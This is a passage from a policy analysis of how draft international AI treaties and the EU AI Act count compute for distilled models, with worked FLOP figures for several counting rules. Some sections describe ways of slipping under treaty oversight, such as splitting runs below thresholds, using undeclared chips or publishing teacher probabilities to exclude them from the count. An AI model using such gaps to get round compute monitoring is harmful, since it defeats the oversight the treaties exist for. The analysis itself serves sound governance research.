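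Monitoring looks more promising than altering individual answers. A provider can't tell a customer's purpose from a single request for a proof, but might be able to from thousands of related requests. Javaheri and colleagues recommend more work on this, but they believe that current systems mostly recognise a campaign afterwards, partly because it is hard to connect accounts in different places. Late detection matters because a student model can need very little data. At the average length of DeepSeek's examples, the 10 billion tokens in the worked example are about 1.9 million answers, and a provider might well notice that many. But the thousand traces that nearly doubled one student's score in contest mathematics would not stand out from ordinary use.

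If a model refuses to answer questions in a dangerous field, its developer doesn't have to distinguish legitimate customers from distillers. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that these stopped a rival's attempt to distil its cyber skills. Legitimate security researchers also lose access, but that might be acceptable under a treaty concerned with a few dangerous abilities. Refusals would be much harder to justify for general reasoning or programming, because so many people use models for these tasks.

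## The MIRI draft applied to a distilled model

Articles I to IX of the MIRI draft, which contain its rules on training, chips and research, do not mention distillation or synthetic data (training data that a model has written or rewritten). A developer who wanted to distil a model under the agreement would have to infer what it allows from more general provisions.

### What counts as a training run

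The draft bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and post-training runs above $10^{23}$ FLOP. Other runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) need approval before they start. Smaller runs need neither approval nor a report.

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and their examples include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A teacher's parameters don't change while it writes text or computes probabilities, so running a teacher to produce data is not training under this definition, and none of the operations involved count toward any threshold.

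The definition is harder to apply when the teacher runs alongside the student. In on-policy distillation, the student writes text, the teacher scores it, and the student is updated, in a cycle that repeats many thousands of times. An inspector could reasonably count all of this as one process that optimises parameters. In the worked example with 10 billion tokens, updating the student takes $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, far below the Monitored Threshold. Adding the teacher's scoring and the student's writing brings the total to $1.04 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, just above it. A developer using logit distillation can avoid the question by storing the teacher's probabilities before the student's training begins, but this doesn't work for on-policy distillation because the teacher can't score text that the student hasn't written yet.

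Many developers train with less precise numbers to make each operation faster, but this doesn't lower the count. The draft uses the total number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

### The worked example under the draft

| Step | FLOP | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | $10^{26}$ | Illegal once the agreement is in force, unaffected if earlier |
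| Training the student on 5 trillion tokens | $9 \times 10^{23}$ | Legal with approval and monitoring |
| Computing the teacher's probabilities for those tokens | $4 \times 10^{24}$ | Not a training run |
| Generating 10 billion tokens with the teacher | $8 \times 10^{21}$ | Not a training run |
| Fine-tuning the student on them | $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ | Legal without a report |

Before the student's main run can start, the developer's government has to report it to the Coalition Technical Body, which would administer the agreement's technical rules. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site then have to approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or ask for changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. During training, the technical body can ask for checkpoints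 and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

A developer who trains the student on a teacher's probabilities would find it hard to hide this from the inspectors, because the code would contain a loss term that refers to a teacher and the data would include thousands of terabytes of stored probabilities. But the draft has no rule against computing those probabilities, even though this takes four times as many operations as the Strict Threshold allows for training.

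If the developer uses the teacher's text instead, the student's main run on ordinary web pages goes through the same inspection. The fine-tuning comes later, as a separate run that uses less than a fifth of the Monitored Threshold, so the reporting, the inspectors and the approved list don't apply to it. The most text the developer could use before monitoring begins is

$$\frac{10^{22}}{6 \times (3 \times 10^{10})} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{10} \text{ tokens},$$

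or about 56 billion. This is thirteen times the size of the dataset that DeepSeek used for its distilled students, and equals about 10 million answers of the same average length. A 7-billion-parameter student could train on about 240 billion tokens. Repeated passes over the same text count each time.

The ban on post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP would limit the 30-billion-parameter student to about 560 billion training tokens. Of the extraction campaigns that Anthropic reported, only Alibaba's might have collected that many.

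A developer with more than 56 billion tokens could also divide them among several runs. Article IV applies the thresholds to each run and has no rule for adding successive runs together, so two runs of 50 billion tokens would both escape monitoring. An amplify-and-distil loop could proceed through short runs in the same way. Scher and colleagues' commentary describes the thresholds as limits on the total operations used to train an AI. But if inspectors added up everything, any fine-tuning of an old model that had already passed $10^{24}$ FLOP would be illegal, and the separate limit for post-training would have little purpose. Inspectors could close the gap by adding up only the post-training of each model, but the draft doesn't require them to.

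### Existing models as students

Under the draft, any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so the limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP applies to that training even if the model's original training used far more. Scher and colleagues explain that a treaty can prevent large modifications to public open-weight models even though it can't stop people from using them.

The experiments with reasoning traces suggest that small modifications are enough. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of its 32-billion-parameter student used compute equal to about a fifth of the Monitored Threshold, and the run by Muennighoff and colleagues used less than one eight-hundredth. Anyone could download the same Qwen base models and repeat either experiment without telling the coalition. The same is true of pruning, since NVIDIA's retraining of its 8-billion-parameter model used about half the Monitored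 Threshold.

Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that, on some science and mathematics benchmarks, a model without reasoning training would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. If a student can learn much of this reasoning skill from a teacher's traces, a modification that the draft treats as too small to report can make up for a large difference in training compute, at least on such benchmarks.

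A developer who wants the strongest possible student would therefore probably not train the 30-billion-parameter model in the worked example. An old open-weight model is a better starting point, and using one also avoids the inspection of the main training run.

### The list of approved techniques

The draft's AI Technique Whitelist looks like the simplest way to restrict distillation. The Coalition Technical Body would decide which techniques are on it. If the list left out logit distillation, the student in the worked example could not legally train on the teacher's probabilities for 5 trillion tokens.

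The technical body is unlikely to leave distillation off the list, given the list's purpose. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to look for unfamiliar methods because these would be evidence that someone had secretly done forbidden research. Distillation has been public for more than a decade, and the leading companies use it routinely, so finding it in a developer's code would not be evidence of secret research. The technical body would need a separate reason to leave it out.

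The list is also poorly suited to output distillation. The same code can train a student on a teacher's text or on text by people, and only the data differ. Inspectors would receive the data, but they often couldn't tell whether a person or a model had written a given page. A rule against all model-written text would also exclude much of the recent web, since people post model outputs online. And the list applies only above $10^{22}$ FLOP, so no entry on it would affect the fine-tuning in the worked example.

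### Restrictions on research

Article VIII applies to smaller projects because it sets no compute minimum. It restricts research on training general-purpose AI if the results would greatly increase a model's abilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. It also restricts training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". The technical body would either ban a line of research or allow it under supervision.

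These provisions cover the development of new methods, so a developer who applies a published distillation method isn't doing restricted research. It would also be hard to argue that ordinary distillation was designed to evade a treaty, since companies developed it to make models cheaper to run. The clause on evasion would apply more clearly to someone who set out to find the strongest student model that fits just below the Strict Threshold.

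Whether better distillation counts as a dramatic reduction in compute is a matter of judgement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their example of much faster progress is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which cut the compute by a factor of 7.2. In the worked example, a good teacher had the same effect as multiplying the student's compute by between two and three, which is at most about a year of ordinary progress. An improvement on existing distillation methods would usually add less than that.

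The technical body can change the boundaries of restricted research, so it could settle the question by explicitly adding distillation. It could then stop projects like the one by Guha and colleagues, who ran more than a thousand small experiments to find which reasoning traces make the best training data. Article VIII exempts research on specific applications that doesn't advance general abilities, so work on a small distilled model for medical diagnosis might still be legal.

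Enforcement would depend on knowing what researchers are doing. The draft suggests interviews, monitoring of where former AI researchers work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues expect large secret efforts to attract attention but acknowledge that a small one might need only a few people and common hardware, which can be enough for research on distillation.

### Changing the thresholds and definitions

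The technical body's Director-General could lower the compute thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would last thirty days, after which it would need approval from the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

Lower thresholds would be of limited help. The Monitored Threshold would have to fall more than fivefold to cover the fine-tuning in the worked example, and more than 800-fold to cover a run like the one by Muennighoff and colleagues. A single H100 reaches that lower level in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues chose $10^{22}$ FLOP partly to leave hobbyists alone, since reaching it takes about a week on 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. A threshold 800 times lower would require approval for experiments that many students and small companies carry out today.

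A lower Strict Threshold would be more effective at limiting new students. If a good teacher has about the same effect as tripling a student's training compute, a limit of $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would leave distilled students roughly as capable as undistilled ones trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP. The lower threshold would not affect existing base models. The factor of three also comes from a scaling law for logit distillation, so it doesn't account for everything a student might learn from reasoning traces.

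The technical body can also propose changes to the draft's technical definitions. Redefining a training run to include some of the teacher's operations would close part of the gap without a full amendment, but any member of the Executive Council could veto the change.

The technical body would need to know how capable small models had become before deciding whether to change anything. Article XIII lets it test models from declared training runs. In the worked example, it could test the student after the main run but might never see the version fine-tuned on the teacher's answers. It could compensate by fine-tuning the models it receives on a good set of reasoning traces before testing them. The commentary on Article XIII already describes a similar problem, in which a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better.

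### Monitoring chips and restricting access

The draft requires any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Inspectors there may use cameras, power measurements and records of what each chip is doing to make sure nobody carries out forbidden training. They may also limit the speed of connections between chips, since training currently needs much faster connections than inference does.

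A teacher model that writes text or computes probabilities is doing inference, so it would pass these checks. Inspectors would probably notice a job as large as computing probabilities for 5 trillion tokens, but they would have no clear grounds to stop it if the operator described it honestly.

The smaller project could avoid declared facilities altogether once the student's main run was over. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s can perform $10^{22}$ operations in 7.3 days, at 8-bit precision and half of peak speed. At that rate, the teacher would write its 10 billion tokens in about six days and the student would train on them in little more than one. In practice, models usually generate text well below half of peak speed, so the teacher might need several weeks. Memory is not an obstacle either. The teacher's 400 billion active parameters fill about 400 gigabytes at 8-bit precision,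 and 16 H100s have 1,280. (Many large models also have inactive parameters, which need memory too.)

Scher and colleagues suggest an optional restriction in their notes on Article VI, which covers the production and sale of chips, but it isn't part of the article itself. Member countries could bar countries outside the agreement from using their AI models through APIs or renting their chips. This would make output distillation from closed models harder for developers in those countries, though they could still download open-weight models. It wouldn't stop a developer in a member country from using a teacher that runs abroad, which is the hardest of the three cases described earlier.

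The draft deals with that case mainly by trying to prevent the foreign teacher from existing. Members would deny outside countries AI chips and the equipment to make them. If an outside country still moved toward superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its facilities. For a secret teacher inside a member country, the draft relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. If these measures failed, the rules on training would not prevent a small student from learning from the teacher's text.

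### Why existing models stay in use

The draft would preserve access to current AI services and public open-weight models. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of these services, and in August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. The draft can therefore concentrate on training.

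Scher and colleagues consider inference harder to police than training. An inspector can more easily tell whether a facility is training a new model than whether an existing model there is doing something dangerous. Many companies already watch for customers who try to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues find it unclear how complete this monitoring is, or whether it would become less reliable as models improved.

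Their reasoning suggests a defence of the draft. Students are usually weaker than their teachers, so if every legal teacher is safe to use, a distilled student should generally be safe too. The main exceptions are students that improve further through reinforcement learning or an amplify-and-distil loop, and students that combine the skills of several teachers.

The defence also depends on when the agreement takes effect. If it took effect now, models much stronger than those of August 2025 would all be legal teachers, and the judgement from that month doesn't cover them. If some of them proved dangerous, governments would have to control their use as well, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

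Distillation would make those measures harder to enforce. The teacher in the worked example needs at least five H100s to hold its parameters, while the student fits on one, which costs about $30,000 at the draft's 2025 prices. Many more people could own and hide the hardware for the student than for the teacher.

### Other versions of the draft

A website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has another version of the agreement. Its Article IV has the same three thresholds but an easier approval process. If the international agency doesn't respond to a report within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, unless the agency has asked for more time. This version has no approved list of techniques and doesn't require inspectors to approve a run on site.

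The research rules on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website are stricter than those in the paper by Scher and colleagues. The website's Article VIII restricts any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would make the models more capable or AI development more efficient, even slightly. Article II includes data generation among these methods, so research into better ways of producing text with a teacher would fairly clearly count. The paper has the same definition, but its research article doesn't use the defined term and applies only to larger improvements. However, the website's version has no clause about methods designed to evade the thresholds. None of these three website articles mentions distillation or synthetic data.

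The 2026 publications don't change how the agreement would treat a distilled student. MIRI's *Summary* of the November 2025 paper repeats the three thresholds and the requirement for American and Chinese approval. It omits the approved list and the clause on evasion, and it doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data. Scher and colleagues also published a shorter paper in the proceedings of a 2026 conference. It has the same limits of $10^{24}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP and refers readers to the full paper for the text of the articles.

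A revised version of the full paper measures groups of chips by memory as well as speed, so chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes between them have to be in a declared facility even if they are slow. Scher and colleagues added the memory threshold to prevent people from spreading illegal training over many small sites. It also limits teachers run on undeclared chips to roughly 1.3 trillion parameters at 8-bit precision. The teacher in the worked example is well below that size.

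### Responses to the objection

In defending their ban on research, Scher and colleagues warn that a future innovation that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning would be a major risk to the agreement, because it might come with little notice. Training on reasoning traces fits this description quite well, but it was already public when they published the draft. A ban on research can slow further improvements to such a method, but developers would still know how to use it.

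Ruiloba Portilla responds more directly in an essay mentored by Peter Barnett, one of the draft's authors, though the views are Ruiloba Portilla's own. The essay concludes that training-compute thresholds are still useful because models trained with more compute perform better however long they are allowed to reason. It accepts that the amplify-and-distil argument "remains a challenge" and recommends tracking how much models gain from inference so that the coalition can adjust the thresholds. Adjusting them is sensible for new models, since a lower Strict Threshold can allow for what a teacher adds. It helps much less with old open-weight models, because developers can improve them with so little compute that a threshold low enough to cover this work would also cover ordinary research and hobby projects.

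## How other published treaty drafts treat distillation

The MIRI draft restricts training runs but leaves existing models in use, so it does little to limit what a student gains from its teacher. Other proposals set different limits, and some would stop the project in the worked example. Several come from the same few people. Tolga Bilge proposed a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) in 2023, and Miotti drew on it for the compute-cap treaty. Bilge, Miotti, Dave Kasten and James Newport later wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, reviews these texts and proposes another, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

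### Which compute counts

Miotti's draft treaty sets two compute thresholds. States would ban AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system above the Danger Threshold of $10^{21}$ FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as outside audits. Article II bases both thresholds on "the compute required to develop" a system, and Article I defines compute as the resources "used to train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models.

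The treaty doesn't state whether a student's total includes work done by its teacher. On a generous reading, the total includes at least the teacher's inference, because the treaty defines compute to include running models, and a developer has to run the teacher to distil from it. This reading has decent textual support. The thresholds are the only obligation that uses the word "compute", so the definition's reference to running models would have no purpose if only training counted. A developer could reply that the definition is just a general description of computing, and that developing a system means training it.

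On the generous reading, the student in the worked example that learns from its teacher's probabilities comes to $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, nearly five times the limit. The version that learns from 10 billion tokens of text comes to $9.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, just under the limit. To put that version over the limit too, an inspector would have to argue that the teacher's own training was "required" because the text could not exist without it. The total would then be about a hundred times the limit, but the treaty's wording supports this argument much less.

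The treaty is clearer than the MIRI draft that its thresholds apply to a system rather than a single training run, so a developer can't avoid them by dividing the work into small runs. An amplify-and-distil loop would eventually push the student model over the limit, making it illegal.

Article I's definition of FLOP as "single-precision (32-bit)" operations could undo much of this. Developers now mostly train at 16-bit or lower precision, and the treaty has no rule for converting those operations. Read literally, the definition would cover hardly any of their training. If officials counted each 16-bit operation as half of a 32-bit one, the limit would in effect double.

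The Conditional AI Safety Treaty lets AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set the compute threshold and "decide how it is calculated". *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes a disagreement over whether such thresholds should cover pre-training alone or also post-training and inference, and calls the choice of method a priority for research. That disagreement is about a model's own compute. The institutes could adopt a rule that counts the teacher's compute, but the proposal does not call for one.

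The same proposal would have cloud companies report how much compute each customer uses, which would reveal some distillation projects. A developer who rents chips to run the teacher over 5 trillion tokens would appear in the reports with $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The reports would not show a developer who buys the teacher's answers through an API, because the teacher's owner runs the chips.

TAISC has the lowest limit of these proposals for ordinary developers. According to the summary in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and nobody could exceed $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The summary mentions no rule for a teacher's compute. The student in the worked example would be illegal outside the laboratory anyway, because its own training takes nine times the lower limit. A student of the same size could train on only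 about 560 billion tokens within that limit.

### Access to large models and their outputs

The most effective provision against distillation in Miotti's treaty is Article II, which bans the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any system above the Moratorium Threshold and makes no exception for models that already exist. The teacher in the worked example took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, so running it to produce even one page of training text would be illegal. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors who found the same teacher generating training text would have no clear grounds to stop it.

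This protection would make it illegal to own any of the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues counted above the limit by mid-2025, including copies that people had downloaded to their own machines. Enforcing the ban would also require inspectors to check whether chips are running forbidden systems. Miotti's rules don't provide for that. Article V calls only for checks that declared chips are not being used "to develop" such systems.

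The ban also has gaps even if everyone obeys it. Stored text and probabilities are not AI systems, so a developer could keep a teacher's answers after deleting the teacher. For example, anyone could keep training students on the 1.2 million reasoning traces behind OpenThinker3. Some teachers would also remain legal, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (at $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP) and probably Qwen 3.5 Flash. A small model that learned from much larger ones before the treaty could legally pass on some of what it had learned.

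Article IV covers access to a model's outputs only in an emergency. States would have to develop and test plans to stop "the proliferation of a dangerous artificial intelligence model", and the treaty gives the example of withdrawing access to the model's programming interface. A government could argue that large-scale distillation is a form of proliferation and cut off access when it discovers the distillation, but by then the developer responsible may already have enough text to train its own model.

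International laboratories raise a different problem because they would be a lawful source of strong teachers. Under TAISC, the joint laboratory could train a model with 250 times the compute allowed to anyone else. If it published that model's weights or sold access to its answers, developers everywhere could distil from it. The capacity gap would limit a small student's gains, but they could still be considerable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes another 2023 proposal that Miotti co-wrote, which would give a similar consortium exclusive rights above $10^{24}$ FLOP. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty rejects exemptions of this kind, so an international laboratory would face the same audits as a company.

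Those audits cover the developer's information security, partly to prevent attackers from stealing a model's weights and fine-tuning them. Better security would also help against distillation, because a stolen teacher could be used for every method of it, but it would not stop paying customers from training a model on the answers they receive.

The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* would widen access to model outputs. It combines falling compute thresholds with "Safe APIs", which give access to models whose abilities stay within estimated safe limits. These are meant to weaken the incentive to race by giving people useful AI that they don't have to build themselves. Distilling from such a model should normally be safe too, but the estimate of safe limits would have to account for student models that learn from several teachers or are trained further.

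### A ban on AI that improves AI

*A Narrow Path* is a plan for legislation and institutions, not the text of a treaty. Its first phase is a set of national laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and its second would create international institutions to maintain those limits. One of its safety conditions, "No AIs improving AIs", could cover distillation without mentioning a teacher's compute.

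*Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) quotes the condition as forbidding any AI to have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". According to the critique, the plan would still let a model correct typing errors or write trivial functions, but not let a language model train itself by optimising its parameters. Distillation falls between these examples.

On-policy distillation is the clearest case, because the teacher's scores determine how the student's parameters change at every step, which is hard to call a minor role. With output distillation, a developer could say that engineers improved the student and that the teacher only answered questions, as it would for any customer. This defence is weak when the teacher wrote all of the fine-tuning data, but stronger when the developer trains on web pages, some of which happen to include text from other people's chatbots.

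According to the critique, any line between major and minor roles will be either too restrictive to enforce or too weak to be useful. Distillation shows how hard the line is to draw. In the experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, the teacher's role was minor if judged by the amount of text but major if judged by the result. Its thousand traces were a tiny fraction of all the text the student had seen, yet they nearly doubled the student's score on a mathematics contest.

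In a discussion of the plan, its authors told the same critic that the rule covers only "found systems", meaning AI found through mathematical optimisation rather than code written by people. They see this as a way to avoid restricting most software. This definition doesn't exempt distillation, because optimisation produced both the teacher and the student. Another reader pointed out that it would seem to cover nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT.

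ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for national governments, has a stricter version. It prohibits systems that "improve or develop other AI systems", without the word "major", and also applies this prohibition to models below its compute thresholds. A regulator could prosecute a developer who broke the rule and delete the developer's systems. Under this wording, a government could reasonably ban all three methods of distillation. But it could also ban a model that filters spam out of training data, so it would probably have to write exceptions, and commercial distillation would be an obvious candidate.

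The rule's purpose may matter when officials write those exceptions. The critique describes the rule's aim as keeping the feedback loop of AIs improving AIs slow enough for people to supervise. Although one round of distillation from a large model into a small one is barely a loop, an amplify-and-distil project is one, so the rule fits such a project far better than a compute cap does.

The licences in ControlAI's brief would affect the worked example less than its prohibitions would. Developers would need a licence for training runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP, which covers the teacher but not the student. Data centres would need a separate licence above $10^{17}$ FLOP per second, the peak speed of about a hundred H100s. A site just below that limit, running at half of its peak speed, could train the student from scratch in seven months. It could generate the 10 billion tokens from the teacher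 and fine-tune the student on them in a few days.

A third licence covers applications built with a licensed model and would require checks on modifications that make the model more capable. A student pruned from a licensed teacher is fairly clearly a modification. The licence would cover a separate student trained on the teacher's text only if the regulator decided that using a model's answers as training data counts as building an application.

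### A limit on parameters

A limit on model size applies regardless of how much compute is used in training. In the brief for a 2023 student competition, an Australian campaign group asked for draft treaties that would ban training machine-learning "models (or combinations of models)" with more than 500 million parameters. That limit is below the size of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. An article by Eliezer Yudkowsky inspired the brief, but the organisers compiled the provisions themselves.

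The student in the worked example has 60 times as many parameters as this limit would allow. Even the smallest student that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers has 1.5 billion parameters, three times the limit. If fine-tuning counts as training, the limit also covers it, and nobody could legally fine-tune an old 32-billion-parameter model on a thousand traces to improve it. The compute cap in the MIRI draft allows that without a report.

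A limit this low would restrict what distillation can achieve, because a student's size sets a floor on its loss. In the scaling law by Busbridge and colleagues, the floor for a 500-million-parameter model is about 2.20, however much text it is trained on. The 30-billion-parameter student reaches a loss of 1.744 without any teacher. In the on-policy experiments by Bao and colleagues, the 500-million-parameter student also did far worse than the larger ones.

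The words "combinations of models" were presumably meant to stop developers from splitting a large model into several small ones that work together. Someone could also read them as covering the teacher and student in on-policy distillation, since both run throughout training. The two together could then have at most 500 million parameters. This reading doesn't work as well when the student learns from the teacher's stored text or probabilities, because the student then trains alone. Distillation can also get around the wording because a single model within the limit is legal however many others taught it.

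Most later proposals prefer limits on compute to limits on parameters. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that Heim and Koessler, like *A Narrow Path*, consider compute easier to monitor. The campaign group PauseAI uses both measures, along with a criterion for models expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Parameter limits deserve more attention for distillation, because a teacher can supply better training data but can't remove the constraint of the student's size. Such a limit is hard to set, because 500 million parameters would ban nearly all useful language models and 30 billion would permit students that already perform well.

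### Limits on what a model can do

Some proposals limit a model's abilities directly, so they would apply whether or not it was distilled. Miotti's treaty sets compute thresholds but also bans human-level AI, which it defines by performance across "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". A distilled student that met this definition would be illegal however little compute its training used. The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, which Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed in 2024, uses levels of risk instead of compute, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Only an international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could exceed an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed.

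The Conditional AI Safety Treaty lets safety institutes add other measures to their compute threshold. The institutes could require an audit of any model that scores above a certain level on a set of benchmarks, which would cover a strong student model trained with little compute. But someone would first have to notice that the student existed, because the proposal doesn't require developers below the compute threshold to report their models.

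*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* tries to solve this problem by concentrating most of the computing power used for advanced AI in a few secure facilities run by an international organisation. The organisation would prevent anyone from building or running AI above agreed capability levels outside the system. This rule would apply to both teacher and student models, but in the worked example it would be easier to enforce for the teacher than for the student, which fits on a single H100.

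All of these rules rely on testing a finished model, which may be too late. Scher and colleagues preferred compute for this reason. Distillation makes the problem worse, because a model could pass its test and then gain a new skill from a few GPU hours of fine-tuning.

### Revising the thresholds

Miotti expected a fixed threshold to become outdated. Article III requires states to meet at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. Miotti calls both thresholds "imperfect proxies" and predicts that dangerous AI will need less compute "due to algorithmic progress and other improvements", giving new prompting techniques as an example. Better distillation also fits this description. Article I defines "algorithmic improvement" to include any technique for reducing the compute needed, but none of the obligations in Articles II to XI uses the term.

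A review can change the threshold without changing what states count toward it. Changing the threshold would be more effective than in the MIRI draft, because a system's compute total includes all of its earlier training. If states cut the Moratorium Threshold to $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, to offset a teacher worth three times a student's own compute, the student in the worked example would become illegal. So would gpt-oss-20b and every copy of it, since the treaty bans possession as well as development. Governments might hesitate to make millions of existing copies illegal.

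Annual meetings may also be too infrequent. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a threshold could be three times too high by the time states next meet. Heim and Koessler recommend revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

### Discussion outside the treaty texts

Miotti's introduction to the treaty, published in 2023, doesn't discuss distillation. The omission is understandable, because the best-known experiment at the time on imitating a commercial model, by Gudibande and colleagues, had found that student models mainly copied ChatGPT's style. *International Agreements on AI Safety* doesn't discuss distillation either, which is harder to explain because it came out in March 2025, after DeepSeek had released its distilled models. A month before it appeared, Pistillo and Villalobos had analysed distillation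 as a legal loophole, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) had recommended counting all of a project's upstream compute, partly to close loopholes "especially involving distillation".

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges the wider problem of "technical ambiguities in FLOP accounting" and cites Pistillo and Villalobos among the works that discuss them. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* goes further and includes the teacher's training in its definition of a distilled model's compute.

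| Proposal | Threshold | Teacher's compute | Outputs and weights | Distillation or synthetic data named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | $10^{24}$ FLOP banned, $10^{21}$ regulated | Not stated, though "compute" includes running models | No possession or use above $10^{24}$, emergency withdrawal of access | No |
| TAISC, as summarised in *International Agreements on AI Safety* | $10^{23}$ FLOP outside the joint laboratory, $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ for everyone | No rule in the summary | No rule in the summary | Not in the summary |
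| *A Narrow Path* and ControlAI's brief | Training licence above $10^{25}$ FLOP (brief) | No counting rule in the brief | AI may not improve other AI, licence for some applications (brief) | Not in the plan's executive summary or the brief |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Safety institutes decide | Safety institutes decide | Security audits, no limit on outputs | No |
| Student competition brief, 2023 | 500 million parameters | Irrelevant to the limit | No specific rule | No |
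| MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ FLOP banned, $10^{23}$ for post-training, approval above $10^{22}$ | Not counted | Existing models stay available, optional limits for outside countries | Not in Articles I to IX |
| Keep the Future Human | $10^{27}$ FLOP | Training counted | Separate measure for the rate of inference | Yes, both |

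## Rules for counting a teacher's compute

Most of the treaty drafts either leave a teacher's compute out of a student's total or have no clear rule for it. The table shows two cases of the worked example under five possible rules, using the MIRI draft's cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP. In the first case, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all 5 trillion tokens of its training text. In the second, the developer trains the student on ordinary text and then fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens written by the teacher.

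| Rule | Student trained on probabilities | Student fine-tuned on text |
|---|---|---|
| Count the student's training only | $9 \times 10^{23}$, legal | $9.02 \times 10^{23}$, legal |
| Add the teacher's inference | $4.9 \times 10^{24}$, illegal | $9.1 \times 10^{23}$, legal |
| Add the teacher's training as well | $1.05 \times 10^{26}$, illegal | $1.01 \times 10^{26}$, illegal |
| Lower the cap to $10^{23}$ for distilled models | Nine times over, illegal | Nine times over, illegal |
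| Cover every student whose teacher exceeded the cap | Illegal | Illegal |

Only the second rule treats the two cases differently, because the teacher processes 500 times as many tokens in the first case.

### Counting the teacher's inference

European law comes closest to this rule. Recital 111 of the AI Act, a passage that helps courts interpret the binding articles, counts synthetic data generation toward a model's cumulative training compute, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, including the compute a teacher model uses to generate private training data. They also have to count the compute for discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must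 count the compute for all 100.

Discarded answers could put the second case over the cap. If the teacher answers every question 16 times and the developer keeps only the best answer, generating 10 billion usable tokens takes $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP instead of $8 \times 10^{21}$, bringing the project's total to $1.03 \times 10^{24}$. A developer who kept every answer could use about 100 billion tokens of the teacher's text before reaching the cap.

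The guidelines don't mention a teacher that computes probabilities for existing text, but the general rule seems to cover it. The student in the first case would then have a total of $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP under European law, which is below the act's systemic-risk threshold of $10^{25}$.

The total stays below that level only because the Commission excludes the compute used to train a parent model in distillation. If the teacher's training were included, both versions of the student would be ten times over. The Commission seems to have changed its position, since *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* lists the Commission's earlier draft as supporting the inclusion of teacher models. The final guidelines give no reason for the exclusion, and they are not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act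 authoritatively.

A developer who reuses a model's weights gets no such exclusion. The Commission counts the compute behind any weights that a new model starts from, so a student pruned from the teacher would start with $10^{26}$ FLOP already counted. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, inherited weights helped students much more than a teacher's probabilities did, which is some evidence for treating pruning and distillation differently. But treating them differently would also give developers a reason to choose distillation over pruning.

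The Commission also exempts the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. If stored probabilities count as synthetic data, the developer in the first case could publish them and then train on them. The $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP used to generate them would no longer count, which could bring the total back under the cap. Publishing 3,000 terabytes would be inconvenient, but a company with several student models to train might find it worthwhile. Anyone else could then use the probabilities too.

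### Counting everything upstream

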